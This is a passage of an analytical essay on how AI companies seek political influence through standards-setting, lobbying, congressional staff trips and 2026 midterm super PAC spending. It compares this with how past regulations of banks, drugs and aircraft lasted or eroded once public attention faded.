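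The writing of technical standards gets even less public attention. Under the AI Act, a company that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Specialists spend months in committees writing these standards, and a large company can pay for their time much more easily than a charity can. The arrangement resembles the Peters Committee, except that the results have legal force.

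Agencies must then interpret the laws the legislature passes. Dickinson notes that large technology companies have the technical and legal staff to influence a draft, comment on the rule, and later go to court over what it means. Writing more detailed rules takes more knowledge, so a legislature that adds detail to prevent evasion can make its officials more dependent on the industry.

### Lobbying money and a trip to Austin

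Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than ten times what either spent in 2023. Meta spent about $26 million, though that covers all issues, not just AI. These are small sums for such companies. Meta's lobbying spending was about 0.02% of the capital spending it planned for 2026. Election spending is separate and much larger.

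The disclosures understate how much lobbying takes place. In 2018 they showed about 12,000 lobbyists and $3.4 billion of spending across all industries, but the political scientist James Thurber estimated the real numbers at almost 100,000 people and $9 billion. Companies also disclose the subjects they lobbied on but not what they asked for. A large rise in spending therefore shows that companies think more is at stake in Washington, but it is very little evidence of whether they are getting what they want.

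American Affairs compares political spending to buying casino chips, which keeps a player in the game without improving the odds. The comparison probably understates the effect of spending on issues the public is not watching, where only one side may be able to afford to lobby.

Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that in May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days. The aides toured sites, attended dinners and met executives and lobbyists from companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung.

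The guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to House Majority Whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of two Democrats who help lead their party's AI task force. These staffers are unknown to most voters, but they draft and negotiate the details of bills that most legislators never read.

Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. It would have barred states from adopting new AI regulations for three years, and the trade association praised it. The timing is weak evidence that the trip shaped the bill, because nobody writes 269 pages in four days and most of the text must have existed before the trip. The draft also required large developers to undergo an outside safety audit twice a year, although the association had lobbied for voluntary safety standards.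 This suggests that the companies did not control the drafting.

The trip is therefore good evidence that the companies had access to the aides, but poor evidence that they influenced them. To show influence, researchers would need successive versions of the text, a record of what the companies requested, and some reason to think the aides would not have made the same changes anyway. The lack of a visible change would not rule out influence, because three days of friendly conversation might mainly affect whom an aide calls months later about a difficult clause.

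### Public attention in 2025 and 2026

Americans were worried about AI well before 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who felt more concerned than excited about its growing use was 37% in 2021, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Concern rose sharply as chatbots became popular and then stayed level for two years.

Those answers measure worry rather than salience. Navigator Research's ranking of AI against other priorities is a better guide to how politicians might have weighed the issue. Yet despite low salience, the industry lost the 2025 Senate vote on the moratorium on state AI laws. Governors and child-safety groups had objected to the moratorium, so organised opponents can sometimes win without much help from the wider public.

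AI became more visible to the public in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, other incidents with AI agents came to light. Safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI resigned and issued public warnings, and several states sued OpenAI.

The polls are consistent with the incidents having raised salience, but they cannot show how much of the change the incidents caused. Navigator's 66% in favour of more regulation and the 76% that Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found in October came from different questions. Electricity bills, fears about jobs and election advertising were also pushing AI into the news.

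Each kind of event probably affects quiet politics differently. An incident gets dramatic coverage that soon fades. A resignation gives journalists an industry expert who disagrees with the company, which weakens the deference that Culpepper thinks managers rely on. A lawsuit may matter longest, because it can make internal documents public and the court will hold hearings whether or not the public is still interested.

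### What happens when attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs described how public concern rises and falls in a 1972 essay on environmental policy, *Up and Down with Ecology*. His issue-attention cycle has five stages:

1. A problem exists and worries specialists, but the public takes little notice.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that society can solve the problem.
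3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Many become discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it, and interest declines.
5. Another issue takes its place, though attention occasionally returns.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from the problem directly, if its causes brought large benefits to many people or to a powerful few, and if it was not exciting enough to hold attention by itself. AI safety clearly meets the second condition, and so far it mostly meets the first. The third is doubtful, because new models and incidents keep arriving, whereas smog looks much the same every year. Attention to AI could therefore last longer than Downs's theory would suggest, or return more often.

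If attention fades, quiet politics should resume, and the industry should recover some of what it lost. *Business lobbying under salience* (Kastner, 2017) traces this pattern in the EU's debate over a tax on financial transactions. Financial companies' lobbying went badly at first, while the public was angry about the financial crisis. As the crisis receded, they circulated research against the tax, linked their case to broader social goals and recruited businesses outside finance. They were then able to weaken the proposal. Fading attention helped them, but they still had to campaign, partly in public.

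The tax had not yet become law, which made it an easy target. Downs's cycle suggests that AI rules face more danger in the years after they pass, when agencies write guidance, update thresholds and ask for money to enforce them. There is also some reason for optimism, because Downs observed that agencies and programmes created at the height of public concern usually outlive it and continue to have some effect. For example, a new office with its own staff keeps reading incident reports after the public has stopped asking about them.

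Companies may change their methods if attention stays high. *How to Disrupt Harmful Corporate Political Activity?*, a commentary on industries that harm health, argues that tobacco companies came under scrutiny much earlier than food and gambling companies, and so had to turn to less open ways of influencing policy. Food and gambling companies can still lobby directly or fund research without seeming unusual. If AI companies follow the tobacco industry, official records of their lobbying will become less informative as public interest in it grows.

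## Election spending and divisions among AI firms

During the 2026 midterms, AI companies and their investors openly sought influence through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but cannot give them money or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to super PACs and to nonprofits that can hide their donors.

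The most obvious use of this money is to elect people who already agree with the donor. It can also frighten legislators, who may avoid sponsoring a bill after seeing a colleague attacked for doing so. A donor who helped a candidate can also expect her to return a phone call, even if she would have won anyway.

Election spending can deter politicians and secure access to them even if voters don't care about AI. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that researchers had catalogued more than 175 ads from AI super PACs by August 2026, and that most did not discuss AI. Ads on other subjects may be more likely to win a seat, but a candidate who wins this way has no mandate from voters on AI policy.

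The AI groups copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund, attacked candidates who favoured rules its backers disliked, and rewarded allies in both parties. After the 2024 elections, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) treats the law as a result of Fairshake's spending, but the new president also favoured the industry, so the spending may only partly explain why the law passed.

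### Two networks from one industry

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Besides Andreessen and Horowitz, its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million, according to Gage. The network has one arm for each party. By April 2026, it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

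Public First started a few months later to counter it, and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections. Even so, a gift for public education leaves more of the other donors' money free for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money.

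Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while large sums went to opponents of regulation, according to KERA News (2026). In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, thinks Anthropic's support for state AI laws provoked Leading the Future.

Disagreement over safety predates both networks, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over it in early 2021. But Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, told KERA News that the fight also mirrors the two companies' commercial rivalry. A rule can help a company by costing its competitor more. If outside testing would cost one developer $2 million, because it already does most of the work, and its competitor $20 million, the first gains an $18 million advantage, but that is trivial for companies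 of this size. A reputation for safety among customers is probably worth more, and Anthropic's founders may simply believe what they say. Andreessen and Horowitz have different interests, because their firm owns stakes in many start-ups and has reason to worry about rules on businesses that merely use AI.

The networks' stated policies are more similar than their ads suggest. CNBC found that both accept some safeguards and mainly disagree about when federal law should override state law. Leading the Future has endorsed Democrats who want to regulate AI over concerns such as privacy and jobs (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). It also supports the final version of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, although it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who had pushed for a stricter version.

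### The 2026 record

Bores ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing him. Rogelberg's total for this race is higher, at $27 million ($19 million for Bores and $8 million against), probably because it includes allied groups. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

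The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The latest counts of their total spending are $72.3 million (Gage) and $79 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Both cover only federal races, so they leave out state campaigns and much of what nonprofits spend.

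According to Gage's breakdown, groups that want stronger regulation outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Not all of the $44.4 million came from AI companies or their staff. It includes spending by Guardrails Alliance, which teachers' unions helped fund, and Tomorrow Together, which a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead.

Many reports combine AI money with crypto money, which accounts for about $170 million of the combined $250 million. The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side of the twelve competitive races with a result. But most of the losing money, $64 million, came from crypto groups in a single race, the Ohio Senate election, where they failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

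The table gives AI money alone, using figures from White, Stan and Gage.

| Candidate | AI group on the candidate's side | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $3.2–4.8 million, depending on the count | Lost |
| Mike Rogers (R), Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million | Lost |
| Susan Collins (R), Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Lost |
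| Aaron Flint (R), Montana House | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina House | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Rhett Marques (R), Alabama House | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Manny Rutinel (D), Colorado House | Public First and an ally | $1.6 million, partly in the primary | Won |
| Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | Won |

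Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that supports the AI industry. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's candidate, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, beat a Republican whom Public First supported. Gage leaves out this race in writing that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered. Public First also backed Democrats who won House seats in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

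### How safe seats produce a high win rate

A network that backs many favourites can report a high win rate even if it loses most of its competitive races. Fairshake said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. She found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%), for an overall rate of 91%. Backing another 74 favourites who all won would have raised that rate to 95%, even if Fairshake's support had not changed any of the results.

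Leading the Future had a similar record in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won and one had lost. Its first three candidates all won Republican primaries in March. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described these wins as all but guaranteeing the network three allies in Congress, because the districts leaned Republican, but one of the winners, Buckhout, lost in November.

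Spending in safe districts can still be worthwhile. If the seat is open, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, so a modest sum there may elect an ally for less than a general-election campaign would cost. If an incumbent is certain to win, the money can buy goodwill. A high win rate could come from either kind of spending, so it doesn't show whether the network can defeat a legislator who opposes it.

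### Data centres and the Democratic wave

Darline Graham took over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July 2026. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an ad by a group supporting Andrews, which claimed that data centres were bankrolling Graham's campaign. So the money meant to help Graham also gave her opponents something to attack.

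A late October poll in South Carolina had the two candidates tied at 48%. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that the country was a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. A similar error in the South Carolina poll would be enough to explain Andrews's win. But Democrats do not usually poll even with their opponents in South Carolina, and the attacks over data centres may have helped her do so.

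Local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think about data centres, because voters are not choosing a candidate or party. Gage reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 such measures across ten states. Campaigners presumably proposed them where opposition was already strong, so the result overstates opposition in the country as a whole. Candidates who oppose data centres do not always win. In a Utah Republican primary in June, Representative Blake Moore beat a challenger who had attacked him over a huge proposed project that he had declined to oppose.

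The Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, which makes it very hard to tell what effect AI money had. Public First backed candidates from both parties, which allows a rough comparison. Of its candidates that Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The exception was Ricketts, whose main opponent was an independent. Of the Leading the Future candidates in the same list, the one Democrat won and all three Republicans lost. Nearly all of these results could have been predicted from the candidates' parties alone.

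The same caution applies to the groups that claim the best record. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed ten candidates between them, including one they both opposed, and all ten lost. Nine were Republicans. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the Democratic wave does not explain his defeat, but a single race is weak evidence of the groups' influence.

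The losses are therefore decent evidence that AI money could not save candidates in a bad year for their party, but weak evidence that it would fail in an ordinary year, when a few hundred votes might decide a seat.

The Leading the Future network calls its work a "multi-cycle effort", points to 2028 and still has over $20 million. The Public First network called the year's result a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, although most of the Republicans it backed lost. According to Stan, Sam Altman conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

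### Does the Bores defeat deter sponsors?

Bores lost to Lasher, but voters did not reject AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on building data centres, and promised after his win to take no cues from either AI company. He was the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor, so Leading the Future may not have caused the result. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network attacked him (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin is on Bores's side, but it is plausible that the attacks made Bores much better known.

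A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill may still find this worrying, because she cares about her career as well as the policy. Losing to someone who agrees with her about AI would hurt her career all the same. Kovacevich thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, and it can influence them whether or not it changed the vote.

This signal is expensive to repeat, however. The $27.9 million that the industry's side spent on federal races would pay for only three campaigns the size of the one against Bores, so most legislators can expect never to face one. Lasher supported the same law and was not targeted in this way. The risk therefore falls mainly on whoever takes the lead, and a cautious legislator might leave that to someone else. If every legislator is equally cautious, nobody introduces the bill, and researchers will find no record of the decision not to.

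Public First's spending counters this threat. Spending in support of Bores was more than twice the spending against him, so sponsors who fear an attack can now also hope for protection. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia refused White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his state Senate election in June. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after November. That seems right for the next year or two, but one narrow defeat in 2028 that is widely blamed on AI money could bring the fear back.

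### When divisions weaken the industry

A divided industry is weakest when one firm supports a rule that the others oppose. The supporting firm can tell legislators that compliance is possible, which makes it much harder for competitors to claim that the rule would ruin them. This matters a lot to officials who cannot check technical claims themselves. The firm can also spend money to defend the rule's sponsors. Its support does not guarantee success, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even after Anthropic had cautiously supported an amended version.

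If all the firms accept that some law will pass, they bargain over its thresholds, deadlines and penalties, and over which level of government decides. Few voters follow these details, though the public sees two sides fighting. Anthropic could sincerely want strict rules and still prefer a version that matches what it already does. Proposals that no large developer likes, such as strict liability for any harm a model causes, may get no company money.

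A division among AI firms can also make existing rules harder to remove, even as it makes new ones harder to pass. Rogelberg writes that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future. This is true of new federal duties, but the network needs Congress to act if it wants to displace state laws. If two well-funded sides block each other in Washington, those state laws stay in force.

AI developers have much less reason to disagree about data centres, because all of them need computing power. They lost the local ballot measures despite this shared interest. This fits Smith's finding that united businesses tend to lose when the public opposes them, and suggests that the industry's opponents can sometimes win without a split among the firms.

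## Why some earlier regulations lasted and others did not

Deadlock in Congress can keep a law in place for a few years, but it does not explain why some laws last for decades. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six American reforms after Congress passed them. He found that passing a reform does not secure it, because its opponents can regroup and later politicians may want something else. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, calls these reforms the hardest kind to achieve because they benefit the general public and have no powerful group behind them.

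Four of the six reforms ran into trouble, according to *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of the book. A 1986 law closed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but by 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which undid the reform. A 1996 law cut farm subsidies, but large subsidies were back by 2002. An attempt to make government purchasing more flexible stalled as officials went back to following procedure. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, but it repealed the expansion about a year later, after wealthier pensioners objected to paying for cover they already had.

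The reforms that lasted were airline deregulation and a system of tradable permits for the pollution that causes acid rain. Patashnik argues that they lasted because they broke up the old coalition and gave companies reasons to invest in the new arrangement. The 1978 airline law set a date for closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, so airlines that wanted protection from competitors no longer had an agency to ask. Airlines reorganised to compete, and those that could not adapt merged or failed. The 1986 tax reform, by contrast, left Congress's procedures and the lobbyists in place, and the pressures that had created the old tax breaks soon created new ones.

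The airline case doesn't apply easily to safety regulation, though. After deregulation, competition drove some of the companies that might have fought to reverse it out of business. A safety rule adds a burden but usually leaves the companies that opposed it in business, with money to lobby against it.

### Feedback, sunk costs and veto points

A law can last because it creates supporters, because companies have already paid to comply with it, or because repeal is difficult. These mechanisms often work together, but each can fail while the others hold.

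Policy feedback is the way a law changes the politics around it by giving people money, organisations or new beliefs that affect whether the law survives. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), point out that it often doesn't occur. It is strongest when a law quickly gives visible benefits to people who can organise. Medicare was running within a year of its passage in 1965, and retired people have defended it ever since. Safety rules start at a disadvantage because nobody knows who would have been hurt without them. Their defenders have to come from elsewhere, such as the regulator's staff or companies that do well under the rule.

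Sunk compliance costs reduce a company's incentive to lobby for a rule's repeal. Suppose a company must spend $100 million to set up the systems a rule requires and $10 million a year to run them. Repeal would save it both sums before it has spent anything, but only the $10 million a year once the systems are in place. The company still gains from repeal, so it will defend the rule only if repeal would also cost it something, for example because new competitors would no longer have to spend the $100 million. Patashnik and Zelizer therefore distinguish between money spent on compliance and changes to a business that would be expensive to reverse.

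Veto points are places where someone can block a change, such as a legislative chamber, a president or a court. They make a law hard to pass and then hard to repeal, even if it is unpopular. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) examines 3,590 attempts to reform business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. In rich countries, 95% of reforms that could use existing law, such as putting tax returns online, succeeded, compared with 80% of those that needed a new law. Part of this gap is probably because new laws tend to make more controversial changes. The gap still suggests a weakness in safety rules, because an agency can often change guidance or a testing method without facing the veto points that protect the statute.

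In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cited research on how often American government programmes are changed or abolished. Each year for its first ten years, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of being changed or abolished, including a 1% chance of being abolished. If those rates are constant, between a third and two-fifths of programmes are changed or abolished within a decade, and about a tenth are abolished. The risk later falls. This research covers spending programmes, which create beneficiaries more easily than safety rules do, so the rates for safety rules could be higher.

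A different explanation for why policies last is that people stop thinking about them. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff found that this explanation best fit his data on more than 800 American state referendums since 1900, which he summarizes in *How long do policy changes matter*. He compared policies that narrowly passed with policies that narrowly failed. A century later, just under 80% of those that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had failed. He found no evidence that the policies had built their own support.

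This can be compatible with the theory of quiet politics, even though in that theory companies gain when voters lose interest. Freitas-Groff counted a policy as surviving if some version of it was in force, and he found signs that policies that are easier to adjust, such as taxes, persist less. Inattention may therefore help a rule survive while making it easier for the people who still care about its details to change them.

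### Four rules compared

The table asks the same questions about four cases in which governments regulated powerful industries.

| | Dodd-Frank Act, US banks | UK bank capital rules | US drug approval | US aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered it? | The 2008 financial crisis | The 2008 financial crisis | Birth defects caused by thalidomide | No disaster led to delegation; two crashes led Congress to tighten it |
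| Could companies leave? | Hardly, as most of the big banks' customers were American | Some could, and threatened to | They could launch drugs abroad first, but not give up the US market | No, but the country had only one maker of large airliners |
| Who held the expertise? | The banks, and several competing agencies | The banks, then increasingly the Bank of England | Companies ran the trials, and government scientists checked them | Mostly Boeing |
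| What happened as attention fell? | Congress narrowed the act in 2014 and 2018 | Capital requirements held; pressure to ease them grew later | The requirement spread to older drugs; industry fees came in 1992 | The government delegated more work |
| What remained after ten years? | Most of the act, with weaker rules for mid-sized banks | The higher requirements | The whole requirement | The legal requirement, but with Boeing doing most of the checks |

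### The Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act passed largely on party lines, and President Obama signed it in July 2010. It ran to about 2,300 pages but left much of the substance to regulators, which gave the banks many more chances to influence it. Patashnik and Zelizer note that 488 companies and other groups reported lobbying on the act in the first quarter of 2011. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed. Republicans in Congress also refused to raise the agencies' budgets by much, which weakened enforcement in a way few voters would notice.

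Section 716 of the act covered swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that may depend on something like the price of oil. Banks use them both to reduce risk and to speculate. The section required banks to move some kinds of swaps out of their federally insured businesses or lose access to federal help, so that taxpayers would not have to cover the losses.

Citigroup's lobbyists drafted an amendment that would let most of these swaps stay where they were. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that 70 of the 85 lines in the House bill reflected the bank's recommendations. The House passed the bill by 292 to 122 in October 2013, but the Senate did not take it up. In December 2014 congressional leaders put the same text into a $1.1 trillion government funding bill. The funding bill passed by 219 to 206 in the House and 56 to 40 in the Senate, according to Retirement Income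 Journal's *Watchdog group decries change in swaps regulation*. Clifford Chance's *Rollback of Swap 'Push-Out' Rule* (2015) calls the swaps change the first substantive amendment to the text of Dodd-Frank.

The Senate had blocked the separate bill by not acting on it. That no longer worked with the amendment, because anyone who wanted to block it also had to risk shutting down the government.

The banks had not yet had to comply with Section 716 when Congress changed it. In a statement posted by Americans for Financial Reform (2014), Senator Carl Levin complained that regulators had still not finished the rule to enforce it after four years. Citibank had asked in January 2013 for the longest transition the law allowed, partly because related rules were late. This moved its deadline to July 2015, seven months after the change. Because of the delay, the bank had not yet spent most of what compliance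 would cost, and repeal could still save it nearly all of that money.

There was a respectable case for the amendment. In a letter to two members of Congress, Citigroup's deputy general counsel quoted Barney Frank, who co-wrote the act, as saying that Section 716 "added nothing in terms of protection" (Howard, 2015). Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted that moving swaps to another part of the company would make the whole company safer. *Congress's Rollback of the Dodd-Frank Swaps Push-Out Rule* (Warren, 2015) records the opposing argument that the change brought back risks that had helped cause the crisis and benefited four enormous banks. The evidence that Citigroup intended the change and worked for it is unusually strong, but it is less clear whether the public lost much by it.

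Congress left the restriction in place for swaps based on bundles of loans, unless banks used them to manage risk. This was a small concession from the industry because, according to Howard, the market for these swaps had been very small since the crisis.

The 2018 rollback affected more of the act. Dodd-Frank had automatically applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A law signed in May 2018 raised this threshold to $250 billion, but it was not a wholesale repeal (Shearman & Sterling, *First Major Dodd Frank Reform Bill*, 2018). The bill passed the House 258 to 159 and the Senate 67 to 31 (Woodall, Eitel and colleagues, *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*, 2018). Its supporters could present it as relief for community and regional banks, which had a better reputation than Wall Street.

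Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, its own supervisors, and the lower standards it had adopted after the 2018 law. Higher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to a passage quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The rollback therefore plausibly contributed to the failure, though this has not been proven.

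Most of Dodd-Frank was still in force ten years after it passed. Its drafters tried to protect one new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by funding it through the Federal Reserve rather than through Congress's yearly budgets. This worked for some time, but in 2025 Congress cut the agency's maximum funding by almost half. The act's history supports Patashnik's view that a reform is vulnerable if it leaves its opponents' base intact, but it counts against the stronger claim that business wins everything back once the public loses interest. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the banks wanted to weaken the law rather than repeal it, which is roughly what happened.

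### UK bank capital rules

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its shareholders, who take the first losses. *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK* (Bell and Hindmoor, 2017) reports that capital fell from around 30% of British banks' assets in the nineteenth century to 5.5% in the late 1970s and 2.5% just before the 2008 crisis. A bank with capital of 2.5% is insolvent if its assets lose 3% of their value.

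British banks had a lot of structural power. Banking and finance made up about 8% of the economy before the crisis, and most businesses that borrowed to invest depended on bank loans. The banks fought higher capital requirements, yet the government and regulators raised them well above the international minimum. The banks' best-quality capital rose from 7% of their risk-adjusted assets at the end of 2011 to over 11% by 2015. In March 2013 regulators made the banks raise another £27 billion because the banks had underestimated some of their risks.

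Bell and Hindmoor give three explanations, and the one they develop most is that officials changed their minds about what capital does. Banks had described capital as money set aside that they could not lend. An international banking lobby estimated in 2010 that raising capital by two percentage points would destroy nine million jobs in the United States, the eurozone and Japan. From about 2011, Bank of England officials replied that capital is a way to fund loans. For example, a bank with £100 of loans might have borrowed £97.50 and raised £2.50 from shareholders. If it sells another £2.50 of shares and borrows £2.50 less, it doubles its capital and still has £100 of loans.

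The banks could still argue that higher capital requirements would make loans more expensive, because shareholders expect a higher return than the banks' lenders do. Officials answered that banks could borrow cheaply partly because their lenders expected the government to rescue a large bank. By 2013 the banks had stopped claiming in their public responses that higher capital requirements would reduce lending. The banks' place in the economy had changed little, but officials were much less afraid of what they might do.

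Bell and Hindmoor's next explanation is that the Bank of England gained authority and knowledge. In 2011 the government set up a Financial Policy Committee there, with a clear duty to protect financial stability. Ministers could not veto its proposals, and it did not have to consult the banks. The Bank's staff grew from 1,900 in 2009 to 3,600 in 2014, though much of this growth came from taking over supervisors from the old regulator. Britain also resisted a draft EU law that would have limited how far a country could exceed the common standard, and won an agreement that other members would not challenge its higher requirements.

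The last explanation is noisy politics. Scandals kept the banks in the news long after the crisis, especially the revelation in 2012 that some had manipulated LIBOR, an important interest rate. The public was unwilling to believe the banks' warnings.

Bell and Hindmoor acknowledge that it is difficult to say how much each of the three changes mattered, because all of them came within a few years in one country. In late 2014 the banks began a new campaign, and HSBC and Standard Chartered repeated their threats to move abroad. The Chancellor, George Osborne, pushed out the head of another regulator and cut a tax on the banks' borrowing, though he added one on their profits. The capital rules did not change. The banks gained most where ministers were in charge, which suggests that the committee's independence mattered more as public anger faded.

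Bell and Hindmoor's evidence stops in 2015. In 2023 Parliament told the bank regulator to consider Britain's international competitiveness as a secondary objective. Critics had blamed a similar duty for weakening the pre-crisis regulator. In December 2025 the committee lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital from 14% to 13% of risk-adjusted assets, on a somewhat broader measure of capital. This is a modest cut from a level much higher than before the crisis. The case supports the idea that an expert and independent regulator can make a rule last, and contradicts the idea that a rule must first break up the industry or win its support to last.

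### Drug approval after thalidomide

From 1938, American drug companies had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and they could start selling it if the agency did not object within a set period. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill for stricter rules had stalled by the summer of 1962. Newspapers then reported that an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, mainly in Europe. Congress passed a revised bill with no votes against it, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

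Companies now had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug and had to prove in well-controlled trials that it worked. Thalidomide had been a failure of safety, so the effectiveness requirement did not follow directly from the scandal. Kefauver had a bill ready when the public started paying attention.

Requiring approval before sale also gives companies a reason to share information. If a regulator must instead prove that a product is dangerous, the company benefits from withholding what it knows. Under the 1962 law, a drug stayed off the market until the company had answered the FDA's questions. Companies still ran the trials, but government scientists could demand the data and repeat the analysis. No large company could afford to give up American customers to avoid this, although many launched drugs abroad first.

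The law became stronger after the scandal faded, helped by both sunk costs and policy feedback. The FDA applied the new standard to drugs approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had found more than 1,000 products ineffective. Doctors came to rely on its judgement. Companies that had paid for trials had little reason to want competitors to sell drugs without trials, and approval made their own claims more believable.

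The main complaint was that approval took too long. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs, and in the 1980s AIDS activists demanded faster access to treatments. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the FDA committed to deadlines for its reviews. The median time to approve a standard drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the review programme. Congress must renew them every five years, after the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry.

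Review times may have fallen because the FDA had more reviewers, because the reviewers were more lenient, or both. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, but FDA officials disputed their data. After the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn in 2004 over heart attacks and strokes, Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale.

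Of these cases, drug approval best supports the claim that a rule lasts when companies build their business around it. It also shows that a regulator can depend on an industry's money for decades without the industry getting rid of the rule, although the money may affect how carefully the regulator applies it.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

An American manufacturer cannot deliver a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the work. It used to appoint these employees individually, but a 2005 rule let a company run its own certification unit and choose the staff. Boeing's unit began operating this way in 2009.

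Boeing was the only US maker of large airliners and one of the country's biggest exporters, and it was racing Airbus to offer a more efficient plane. Slow certification would have helped a foreign competitor, so Boeing never had to threaten to leave. During the 737 MAX programme, the FAA gave more and more of the certification work back to Boeing, which by late 2016 was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans.

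The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 5 October 2018, President Trump signed a law that encouraged further delegation. A MAX crashed in Indonesia 24 days later, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. China and the EU grounded the plane before American authorities did, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

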